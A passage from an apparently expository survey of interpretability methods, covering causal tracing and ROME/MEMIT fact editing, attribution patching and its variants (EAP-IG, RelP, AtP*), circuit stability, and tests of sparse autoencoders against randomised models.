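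The vectors for related concepts overlap here too, but some of the overlap may come from the model rather than the method. Savietto and colleagues asked their three models whether a picture contained, say, a purple heart among up to 40 coloured shapes. The more the vector for the purple heart resembled that of another shape in the picture, the more often the models made mistakes. When the shape they asked about was present, the correlation between similarity and accuracy was between −0.90 and −0.97. They calculated it from groups of pictures rather than single ones, which usually makes a correlation look stronger, and they didn't change the overlap to see whether the mistakes changed with it. Even so, the models appear to confuse concepts whose vectors overlap. A method that forced those vectors apart might therefore represent the model less accurately.

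## Did causal tracing show where to edit a fact in a language model?

Steering adds the same direction to a model's activations for every input, whereas activation patching copies in an activation from a run on a different input. The choice of that input determines what the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying in an activation from "The Louvre is in" shifts the answer towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. The two prompts have the same language and topic, so the experiment won't detect parts of the model that deal only with those. To find where the model represents the language, a researcher would instead copy activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt.

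### Three runs of the same sentence

Causal tracing, the version that Meng and colleagues used for facts, needs only one prompt, such as the sentence about the Space Needle. Let $P$ be the probability of "Seattle" in the clean run, $P_*$ its probability in the run with noise on the subject, and $P_{*,h}$ its probability when the noise stays but one state $h$ has its clean value. The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of the state are

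$$\mathrm{TE} = P - P_*, \qquad \mathrm{IE} = P_{*,h} - P_*$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6, the total effect is 0.8 and the indirect effect is 0.5, so restoring that one state recovers five eighths of the probability lost to the noise.

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt had large effects, which was expected because the model's answer is computed from them. States in the middle layers at the last token of the subject also had large effects, which was surprising. Restoring the state after layer 15 at that token recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, almost half the loss.

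Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. To get these figures, Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring a single layer's MLP or attention output generally had a negligible effect. The last token also wasn't decisive for every fact. For "Windows Media Player", the model seemed to retrieve the manufacturer at "Windows".

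Meng et al. (2022) concluded that the middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and output stored information about it, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these layers could store any fact equally well.

### From a trace to a rank-one edit

To test this, Meng and colleagues tried to rewrite a fact by changing one matrix in one middle layer. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the MLP's down-projection $W$ as a memory. Its input is a key $k$, such as the neuron activations for "Space Needle", and its output is a value $v$ that carries facts about the subject.

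Suppose $W$ already stores many keys $K$ and values $V$ with the smallest possible squared error. Then $WC = VK^T$, where $C = KK^T$. The edited matrix $\hat{W}$ should keep that error as small as possible while giving exactly the new value $v_*$ for the key $k_*$. Adding this constraint with a Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$ gives

$$\hat{W}C = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves $(\hat{W} - W)C = \Lambda k_*^T$. The constraint $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ then determines $\Lambda$:

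$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The change is "rank one", meaning that it is a column times a row. It moves the output for every key in the same direction but by different amounts. For example, let $k_* = (1, 1)$ and let $C$ have 4 and 1 on its diagonal, so that the stored keys use the first coordinate more. The output for a stored key (1, 0) moves by 0.2 times the gap $v_* - Wk_*$, and the output for (0, 1) by 0.8 times. Without $C$, both would move by half the gap. The formula therefore changes the output less for the key directions that existing memories use most.

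Nobody has a list of the stored keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from Wikipedia text. For $k_*$, they placed the subject after 50 random openings and averaged the neuron activations at its last token. They used gradient descent to find $v_*$, an MLP output that would make the model give the new answer, such as "Paris", without changing how it would continue "Space Needle is a".

In tests of 7,500 false facts on GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one for 100% of the original prompts and 96.4% of reworded ones. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, it gave the true answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100% on the original prompts, but only 40.4% on similar subjects. Editing the "knowledge neurons" of Dai and others succeeded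 in 28.7% of cases.

Edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, as the traces suggested. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they knew where the model stores facts. But they had compared averages over many facts. If the trace for one fact peaks at layer 20, their comparison doesn't show that layer 20 is the best place to edit that fact.

ROME was a test of the hypothesis and changed one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of facts. Their method, MEMIT, collects the new keys in a matrix $K_1$ and the gaps between wanted and current outputs in $R$, and computes

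$$\Delta = RK_1^T(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}$$

where $\Delta$ is the change to the weights and $C_0$ sets how strongly to protect the old keys. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, they used tracing to choose layers 3 to 8. After 10,000 edits that inserted true facts, GPT-J answered 96.7% of the prompts correctly, up from 26.4%, and its accuracy on unrelated facts hardly changed. When they applied ROME 10,000 times in a row instead, accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%.

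### Does a strong trace predict a successful edit?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the traces for many facts in GPT-J peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet the edits still worked. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME to edit each one at nine different layers. For each edit, they measured how much of the possible gain in the new answer's probability it achieved, and compared this with the share of the original probability that tracing restored at that layer.

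At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was close to zero. They then fitted formulas to predict the success of an edit and measured the share of the variation that each formula explained ($R^2$):

| Information used | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect only | 1.6% |
| Layer only | 94.7% |
| Layer and tracing effect | 94.8% |

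Once the layer is known, tracing explains another 0.1%. That figure alone overstates the case against tracing. ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible gain at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% explained by layer probably reflects the last layer's poor results.

Their other experiments left more room for tracing to matter. Hase and colleagues suspected that it might suit a different kind of edit, so they tried five tasks, illustrated here with the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in":

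| Task | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|
| Error injection | Make the model answer "Sweden" |
| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gives when noise hides the subject |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Make it answer "Spain" even with noise on the subject |

They combined these tasks with four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of one layer or five. Across all combinations, the choice of layer alone explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average, and adding the tracing results never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which nobody needs in practice but uses the same noisy input as tracing. They got similar results with GPT-2 XL, another set of facts and other measures of success. This is strong evidence that a researcher can't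 use tracing to work out which layer to edit for a particular fact, at least in models of this size.

### How an edit can work in the wrong place

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what other layers contribute. For example, if layers 16 to 20 together add 4 to the logit for "Seattle", and an edit at layer 6 leads to an extra 10 for "Paris", the model now outputs "Paris" even though layers 16 to 20 still add 4 for "Seattle". Hase and colleagues propose an explanation of this kind and summarise it as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

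This fits the conjecture of Meng and colleagues that any middle layer could hold any fact. If they were right, there was little reason to expect a trace to identify one best layer to edit. The conjecture relies on a study in which reordering a transformer's layers had little effect on its behaviour, but Hase and colleagues cite other work in which reordering layers badly damaged a model. They treat their own explanation as a hypothesis.

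They also defend tracing as a measurement. It can correctly identify which states carry a fact while the model runs without showing where a change to the weights would best alter the answer. Tracing did help to show that the subject's last token matters, and ROME works better there on average than at other tokens. But by the same reasoning, a successful edit is weak evidence that a fact was stored in the edited layer, which removes part of the support that Meng and colleagues claimed for their hypothesis.

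Another defence is that location may matter more for unlearning, where the aim is to remove knowledge rather than overwrite it. If an edit only outweighs the mechanism that supplies the old fact, the fact may still be in the model, so someone who wants to remove a dangerous fact has a reason to find that mechanism. Hase and colleagues came closest to testing this with fact erasure, where tracing also helped little. But they didn't test whether further training would bring the erased fact back, and noise-based tracing is only one way to look for a mechanism, so their result doesn't rule out that a better account of the mechanism would help.

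### How much the trace depends on the set-up

Causal tracing results also depend on seemingly minor choices, such as how the subject of the prompt is corrupted. Using GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of factual prompts, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise to the subject with replacing it with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that was barely visible with replacement. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

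One possible reason is that the training data contained no such noise, so the model's internal parts stop working normally. Zhang and Nanda found some evidence for this in a different task, where GPT-2 small reads "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should answer "Mary". Certain attention heads normally put most of their attention on "Mary". When Zhang and Nanda swapped the names, these heads put most of their attention on the other name. When they added noise instead, the heads divided their attention between the two names. Restoring an earlier group of heads fully recovered the answer after the swap but only partly after the noise.

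The way of scoring the output matters as well. Zhang and Nanda compared the probability of the correct answer with the logit difference, which is the correct answer's logit minus that of a wrong answer. They added up the effects at the subject's last token and divided them by the effects at its middle tokens:

| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
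| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

In traces that corrupted the input with noise and measured logit differences, the middle tokens mattered more than the last one. The last token's special role, the main discovery in the original traces, therefore depends partly on measuring probabilities. Measuring probabilities can also hide parts of the model that work against the correct answer. If the corruption has already lowered the answer's probability to 0.03, restoring such a part can lower it by at most another 0.03.

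Restoring several layers at once also sharpened the peak. With windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. Layers may have a joint effect that none of them has alone, so the result describes the whole window rather than the layer at its centre.

Zhang and Nanda recommend using replacement instead of noise, measuring logit differences, and patching single layers where possible. They don't claim that the results with noise are illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks replacement gave a sharper peak than noise did. Meng and colleagues had tried several kinds of noise and found similar traces, but comparing kinds of noise can't reveal a problem common to all of them.

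Even with a fixed procedure, rewording a prompt can change the layer where the effect peaks. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that three sentences about the Eiffel Tower and Paris traced to layers 12, 16 and 20, and two about the Space Needle to layers 14 and 18. These are only a few examples, but such variation is a problem for ROME, which has to edit one layer for all the wordings of a fact.

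### How researchers choose layers now

Some researchers no longer use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites Hase and colleagues' result and a later study that supports it, and uses gradients to choose layers instead. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests edits to moral judgements, runs ROME at the default layer set by a software library.

Other papers still use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) traces 100 prompts in each of six models and edits the block of neighbouring layers with the largest total effect. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traces rules rather than single facts. In GPT-J, it traced formulas and descriptions of a rule to layers 2 to 4 and examples of the rule to layers 13 to 15, so its method edits the two ranges separately.

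The direct comparisons give mixed results. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) finds that layers and words with larger tracing effects also give better edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies two models that write by filling in blanks rather than word by word. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), edits to Gemma 3 succeeded 95.2% of the time in layers chosen by tracing and 94.8% in the last three layers. Tracing's advantage was larger on a stricter measure of generalisation, 75.0% against 70.9%.

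These studies mostly test which region of a model is best to edit on average, whereas Hase and colleagues asked about individual facts. Tracing may find a good region in some models, as it did in LLaDA. But a researcher can only confirm that by trying edits in several layers, and those trials already show which layer works best.

### What became of weight editing

The edits were less useful than the first scores suggested, partly because repeated edits damage the model. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used ROME and MEMIT to edit one fact after another. The model gradually lost earlier edits and other facts, then broke down. MEMIT delayed the breakdown, though some of its edits failed from the start. Single edits with ROME were also more likely to destabilise the model. ROME's formula may contribute to the forgetting, since its fixed estimate of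 $C$ does not specially protect the keys of earlier edits.

The other problem is that an edit may not carry over to what the new fact implies. A model edited to say that the Space Needle is in Paris should also change its directions to it. Early evaluations mostly tested recall of the fact itself and simple logical consequences. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) designed harder tests and applied them to Llama 3.3 70B, using 24 false facts that ranged from plausible news to an absurd law of gravity. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked the edited model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also argued with it about the fact and told it to check its beliefs.

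They compared AlphaEdit, a newer method that also treats a weight matrix as a store of keys and values, with fine-tuning on synthetic documents. For the fine-tuning, a language model wrote about 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other texts in which the false fact was true. They then trained Llama on these texts and an equal number of ordinary web pages, which didn't require choosing where in the model to put the fact.

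AlphaEdit did badly throughout. It often implanted one aspect of a fact, but the model didn't apply the fact consistently or keep asserting it when challenged. Giving AlphaEdit more rewritten versions of each claim didn't reliably help. The model trained on documents used most of the false facts in related tasks and defended them in debate, but it did less well with the most absurd ones. After training on the false law of gravity, it used the law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text about it.

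The comparison favours the documents in one respect. Slocum and colleagues implanted detailed stories several paragraphs long, and they had to break these into single sentences for AlphaEdit, which works best with a short subject and a short answer. The result therefore doesn't show how the two methods would compare on a simple fact such as the location of the Space Needle. Even so, it shows that a high score on direct questions is weak evidence that a model will use the new fact elsewhere.

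The small size of the edit may not be the main obstacle. When Slocum and colleagues restricted the fine-tuning to rank-one changes, it still implanted the facts after ten passes through the documents. But rank-one fine-tuning usually changes many matrices, while ROME changes one.

### Patching without the noise

Researchers now trust causal tracing much less as a guide to which layer to edit, but patching remains a standard experiment. In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda wrote that the version of patching that uses noise "has not been used much recently", although researchers who edit facts still use it. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching between two real prompts, and advise against the name "causal tracing" because people also use it for patching in general.

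Their guide also warns that researchers who copy states in only one direction can miss parts of the mechanism. Causal tracing puts clean states into a corrupted run, which tests whether a state is sufficient to restore the answer. Putting corrupted states into a clean run tests whether a state is necessary to keep it. Suppose part C of the model produces the answer only if parts A and B are both intact. Restoring A alone doesn't bring the answer back, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting either one destroys the answer. If C needs only one of them, restoring either brings the answer back, while corrupting just one has no effect.

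Real models contain backups of this kind. When a researcher disables an important attention head, another may take over. One study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite found that the replacement made up for about 70% of the loss, which makes the disabled head look less than a third as important as it was. Researchers also use path patching, which lets a copied activation reach only one chosen later part of the model, to see how parts work together. Each of these experiments requires at least one new run of the model for every part or connection tested, so researchers often estimate the effects in large models from gradients first.

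## Does the mathematics of saliency maps live on in circuit tracing?

Attribution patching estimates the effects of activation patching from gradients, so a researcher can score every part of a model at once. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, treats the model as a linear function close to one of the two runs. Let $a$ be an activation, with the value $a_{\text{clean}}$ on the clean prompt and $a_{\text{corr}}$ on the corrupted one, and let $L$ be the output that the researcher measures, such as a logit difference. The estimated effect of copying the corrupted value into the clean run is

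$$\hat{I}(a) = (a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

This is gradient times input with an internal activation in place of the pixel and a corrupted run in place of the zero baseline. If the corrupted activation is zero, the two formulas differ only in sign. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) points out that attribution patching approximates activation patching much as gradient times input approximates covering up part of a picture.

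Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many parts the researcher scores, whereas patching each activation separately needs a new run every time. Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster for scoring every attention head at every token of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations when Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, reads a prompt of 1,024 tokens, which is too many to patch one by one in practice.

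### Saturation and integrated gradients

Saturation made the plain gradient misleading in image networks, and it causes the same problem inside language models. Suppose part of a model outputs $\min(1, a)$, where $a$ is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Copying in the corrupted value lowers the output from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The gradient estimate of this change is the slope multiplied by the change in $a$, which is −3. The slope is 0 at $a = 3$, where the output is flat, and 1 at $a = 0$, so the estimate is 0 if the slope is taken from the clean run and −3 if it is taken from the corrupted run.

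Researchers differ on which run to use for the gradient. Nanda uses the corrupted run and estimates the effect of restoring the clean value, which in this example gives 3 instead of the true 1. Kramár and colleagues use the clean run, which here misses the effect entirely.

Integrated gradients gives the correct answer for this example. Along the path from 3 to 0, the slope is 0 for the first two thirds and 1 for the last third. The average slope is therefore 1/3, and the estimated change is −3 × 1/3 = −1.

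Circuit researchers have adopted this formula openly. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) had applied attribution patching to the connections between parts in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in what one part sends to another by the slope of $L$ with respect to what the other part receives. In 2024, Hanna and others replaced this single slope with the average slope at $m$ points between the two runs and called the result EAP-IG. Marks and others used integrated gradients to find sparse feature circuits, which are made of sparse autoencoder (SAE) directions.

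Averaging over $m$ points makes EAP-IG about $m$ times slower than EAP, so researchers use few points, whereas saliency maps usually needed 20 to 300. The estimate for $\min(1, a)$ is −0.9 with ten evenly spaced points and −0.6 with five.

The result also depends on the path of integration. He and colleagues write the EAP-IG formula with a path between the two inputs, while Zhang and colleagues, who developed a variant called EAP-GP, write it with a path between the two values of an activation. If only one activation moves and everything else stays as in the clean run, the exact integral equals the effect of a real patch. But each part of the model then needs its own series of runs, which is slower than actually patching it. Moving the inputs lets all parts share the same runs, but the integral is then no longer guaranteed to equal the effect of a patch.

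For example, suppose the output is the product of two activations, both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Patching either one changes the output by −1. If both shrink to 0 together, the slope for each falls steadily from 1 to 0 and averages 1/2, so each gets a score of −1/2. These scores divide the total change between the two activations, whereas a real patch measures the effect of changing one alone. The plain gradient at the clean run gives the correct −1, so the slower method isn't always more accurate.

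Zhang and colleagues found that for one connection in a language model, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. EAP-GP therefore takes a route that follows the model's gradients and avoids such flat stretches. On individual datasets, this improved the faithfulness of the circuits by up to 17.7%. The exact integral can still be right when a path has flat stretches, as in the $\min(1, a)$ example, where they cover two thirds of the path. They do more harm when a researcher samples only five points, as in this experiment, because few of those points fall where the output changes.

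### Freezing the non-linear steps

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, borrowed from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead. Their method, relevance patching, keeps the change in activation but replaces the gradient with a coefficient $\rho$:

$$\hat{I}_{\text{RelP}}(a) = (a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \rho$$

In LRP, a neuron's score is its activation times $\rho$. For a linear layer under the simplest rule, LRP again amounts to gradient times input. The two differ at the non-linear steps, where the LRP rules treat part of the calculation as a constant:

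| Step | What the model computes | What the rule holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | A token's numbers divided by their overall size | The size |
| SiLU | $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$ | $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$ |
| Attention | A weighted sum over tokens | The attention weights |
| Gate | The product of two numbers | Half of the product |

These rules are meant to keep the total score the same from layer to layer. Gradient times input alone can change the total. Normalisation gives the same result if every number in a token's list doubles, so gradient times input gives the list scores that add up to zero. Holding the size constant makes the scores add up to the output again. If a gate multiplies 3 by 2, gradient times input gives each factor the full 6, for a total of 12, while the rule gives each factor 3.

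The SiLU rule draws a straight line from zero to the current value instead of using the slope at that value. Applied to $\min(1, a)$ at $a = 3$, this means writing the output as $a \times 1/3$ and holding the 1/3 fixed. The estimate is then −1, which is exact and needs only one backward pass. It is exact only because the corrupted value is 0. If the corrupted value were 2, a real patch would change nothing, but the frozen ratio would still predict a change:

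| Method | Corrupted value 0 | Corrupted value 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real patch | −1 | 0 |
| Gradient at the clean run | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at the corrupted run | −3 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | −1 | 0 |
| Frozen ratio, as in LRP | −1 | −1/3 |

Attribution graphs, published in 2025 by Ameisen and others at the AI company Anthropic, map how learned directions in a language model affect one another on a single prompt. Like the LRP rules, the method holds the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values they had on that prompt. The remaining connections between directions are linear, so a connection's score is the sending direction's activation times a fixed weight, which is gradient times input in a partly frozen model. LRP passes a score back through an MLP's non-linear step, whereas an attribution graph replaces the MLP's neurons with learned directions and makes each active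 direction a node. Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph can show what the model copied from an earlier word but not why it attended to that word.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) takes freezing further by applying it to SiLU, normalisation and attention together. For any one prompt, a single linear map then reproduces the model's prediction almost exactly. This is not very surprising, because freezing a factor at its current value doesn't change the result. The map applies only to that prompt, since the frozen values would be different for another.

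### Scores for words

A linear map of the whole prompt is a sum with one term for each token, so it also shows how much each token contributed. In this sense, the input tokens are the earliest part of the model that a researcher can score. Much of the work on LRP for transformers aimed to score them. Ali and others published the rules for normalisation and attention in 2022, and Achtibat and others published AttnLRP, a version built around attention, in 2024. Both papers dealt with scores for inputs. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied the normalisation rule to the model's internal parts, but left the attention rule out of their experiments.

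Word scores are harder to use with a chatbot than with a classifier, which gives only one answer. A chatbot's reply of 200 tokens contains 200 predictions, each with its own scores for the prompt and the reply so far. Attribution to internal parts has the same limit. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured only single-token predictions and left free-form text to future work.

### Checking the estimate against a real patch

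Unlike a saliency map, attribution patching predicts the result of an experiment that the researcher can run. That experiment is cleaner than greying out pixels because the patched activations come from a real prompt. However, mixing two runs can still put the model in a state it would never reach by itself.

In the first checks of EAP, Syed and colleagues compared its estimates with the effects of real patches in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates explained 27% of the variation in the true effects and overstated their size by about a factor of two. Yet on two of three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand, EAP recovered the known connections better than ACDC, a slower method that uses real patches. Ranking the connections well may be enough to recover them, even when the estimated effect sizes are wrong. Syed and colleagues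 also acknowledge that the hand-made circuits are an imperfect standard for comparison.

Attribution patching does not work with some measures of the output. KL divergence, for instance, measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the clean model's. Before any patch it is at its minimum, zero, so every slope at the clean run is zero, and every estimate is too.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both attribution patching and RelP on 100 pairs of sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary. The table gives the correlation of each with the effects of real patches, where 1 is perfect agreement:

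| Model and part | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, attention outputs | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Small, MLP outputs | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Large, MLP outputs | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP outputs | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2 7B, MLP outputs | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2 7B, residual stream | 0.230 | 0.549 |

RelP came out ahead in 23 of the 24 comparisons, and the most striking result was for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large. Nanda had already warned that the linear estimate works well for small activations, such as the output of one attention head, but badly for the residual stream. The results were weaker for Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested, though we can't tell from one model whether size was the cause. They are still a reason for caution, because researchers most need an estimate that takes little compute when they study large models.

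In Pythia-70M, RelP also found circuits of SAE directions for subject-verb agreement that were about as faithful as those found with ten-step integrated gradients, with a fraction of the computation. Arora and colleagues later used RelP to find their small neuron circuits.

### Parts that attribution patching misses

An error in attribution patching does the most damage when it gives an important part too low a score, because nobody may ever test that part. If the score is too high, running a real patch will reveal the mistake. Kramár and colleagues looked for important parts that had been scored too low in Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights, and found two causes.

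One is saturated attention. Suppose a token gets an attention weight of 0.999, and the corrupted run lowers its score before the softmax by 10. The slope at 0.999 is about 0.001, so the estimated weight falls only to about 0.99, while the true weight would fall to about 0.04. The improved method, AtP\*, recalculates the attention weights from the corrupted run's activations and uses gradients only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all the attention heads takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

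The other cause is cancellation. A part can affect the output both directly and through later layers. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the true total is 1. Overestimating the indirect effect by 11% gives −9.99, so the part appears to have an effect of only 0.01. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for every layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the sizes of the estimates. This breaks up the cancellation, but it adds noticeable computation and helps less when a researcher averages over many prompts.

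Kramár and colleagues recommend actually patching the highest-scoring parts, in order of score. Attribution patching found the most important parts this way with less total compute than any alternative they tried, and AtP\* usually improved on it. The results were only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text. To check for important parts that the scores had missed, they patched random groups of the remaining parts together and calculated a statistical upper limit on the effect of any single one. Saliency maps came with no comparable guarantee, though this one assumes that the effects of the parts in a group roughly add up.

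He and colleagues studied a small network trained to find shortest paths in a graph. Earlier theoretical work had derived the best possible circuit for it, which uses 10 of its 18,240 connections. EAP and EAP-IG both found this circuit, but so did ranking the connections by the size of their weights, so the test was too easy to provide much evidence about gradients. The network's training had also pushed unneeded weights towards zero, and language models aren't usually trained that way.

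### Are the circuits stable, and do they belong to one task?

An estimate can match real patching and still produce a circuit from which we learn little about the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested EAP-IG and RelP on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the highest-scoring 10% of the model's parts. The task's circuit consisted of the parts selected for at least half of the examples.

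They then asked how much of each example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit. They also set the task's circuit to zero and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing other tasks' circuits.

| | Attention heads and whole MLPs | Single MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit found in the task's circuit, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| The same, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
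| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| The same, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of large parts, such as whole MLPs, are stable but hardly specific to their task. Removing another task's circuit does almost as much damage as removing the task's own. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 parts belonged to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole MLPs, so it is unsurprising that the model got worse at everything without them. Circuits made of neurons are specific, but most of the neurons change from one example to the next, and averaging scores over many examples can hide that. Circuits made of SAE directions, which Li and Subramani tried in only one Gemma model, behaved much like neuron circuits.

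For most tasks, removing the circuit did more harm than removing the same number of randomly chosen parts of the same kind, so the circuits do contain parts that matter. But the evidence is against treating a circuit as the mechanism for a single task.

EAP-IG and RelP also found different circuits for the same task. Their circuits of large parts had an overlap of 0.23, measured as the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If each circuit had 100 parts, they would share about 37. EAP-IG's circuits for two *different* tasks overlapped more, at 0.56, or about 72 shared parts out of 100. Saliency formulas gave conflicting results for pictures in the same way, and the problem remains when they are applied to internal parts.

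The problem of choosing a baseline has also returned. A corrupted prompt plays the same role as the black image in integrated gradients, and changing it can change the circuit. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to find circuits without a baseline. They compute gradients with respect to the model's weights for several paraphrases of each prompt and look for directions that the gradients share. They report results comparable to or better than those of the EAP methods on twelve tasks in two small models. But to score a circuit, they still replace its parts with activations from a corrupted prompt, so their evaluation still depends on the choice of baseline.

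### One field or three?

Researchers also attribute a model's output to its training examples. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that work on inputs, training data and model parts is one field whose members have been working separately. They match the methods by technique:

| Technique | Inputs | Training examples | Model parts |
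|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or change one thing | Occlusion | Retrain without one example | Causal tracing |
| Average over combinations | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Use a gradient | Gradient times input | Multiply training and test gradients | Attribution patching |
| Fit a linear imitation | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

The argument is convincing for inputs and parts. The formulas are the same or nearly the same, and the borrowing is explicit in EAP-IG and RelP. Nanda co-wrote the RelP paper with researchers from Berlin who had worked on LRP. Attribution patching is less clearly inherited, because a linear approximation is an obvious thing to try. Kramár and colleagues credit the idea to Nanda and to two papers from 2016 and 2017, neither of which is a classic saliency paper.

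Methods for scoring training examples share these techniques but fit the pattern less well, because they compare gradients with respect to the model's weights and estimate how training would have turned out with different data. Checking a training example's score directly means retraining the model without that example, whereas a researcher can check an attention head's score by patching the head and running the model once more.

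## Which lessons about evaluation were kept, and which had to be learned again?

Circuit researchers reused formulas from saliency maps, but later researchers didn't always adopt the tests saliency researchers had developed to catch bad explanations. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a good case to check because most of these tests already existed when SAEs became popular in 2023.

### Compare with a randomised model

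Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that some saliency maps hardly change when a researcher scrambles the network's weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar test on SAEs. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on those of copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model then described 100 directions from each SAE. To score each description, it read texts with some tokens marked and judged whether those tokens activated the direction.

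In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scoring method can detect failure, though, since scores fell to near chance when Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token's usual numbers.

A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, which probably explains much of the result. An SAE can find a direction that responds only to "Wednesday", and the description "the word Wednesday" fits it perfectly, although the network has learned nothing. To check this, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each direction's activation spreads over different tokens. A direction that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, while in random models it mostly stayed lower. So the SAEs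 found something different in trained models, but the description scores didn't reflect the difference. Entropy can't replace those scores, because the version fed with noise had high entropy too.

Some earlier comparisons had favored SAEs. Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bricken and others in which description scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers. They also found a clearer gap in their own smallest models. In a study of models trained on chess games, SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. As Yona and Greenfeld had argued about saliency maps, the choice of task can determine the result of such a test.

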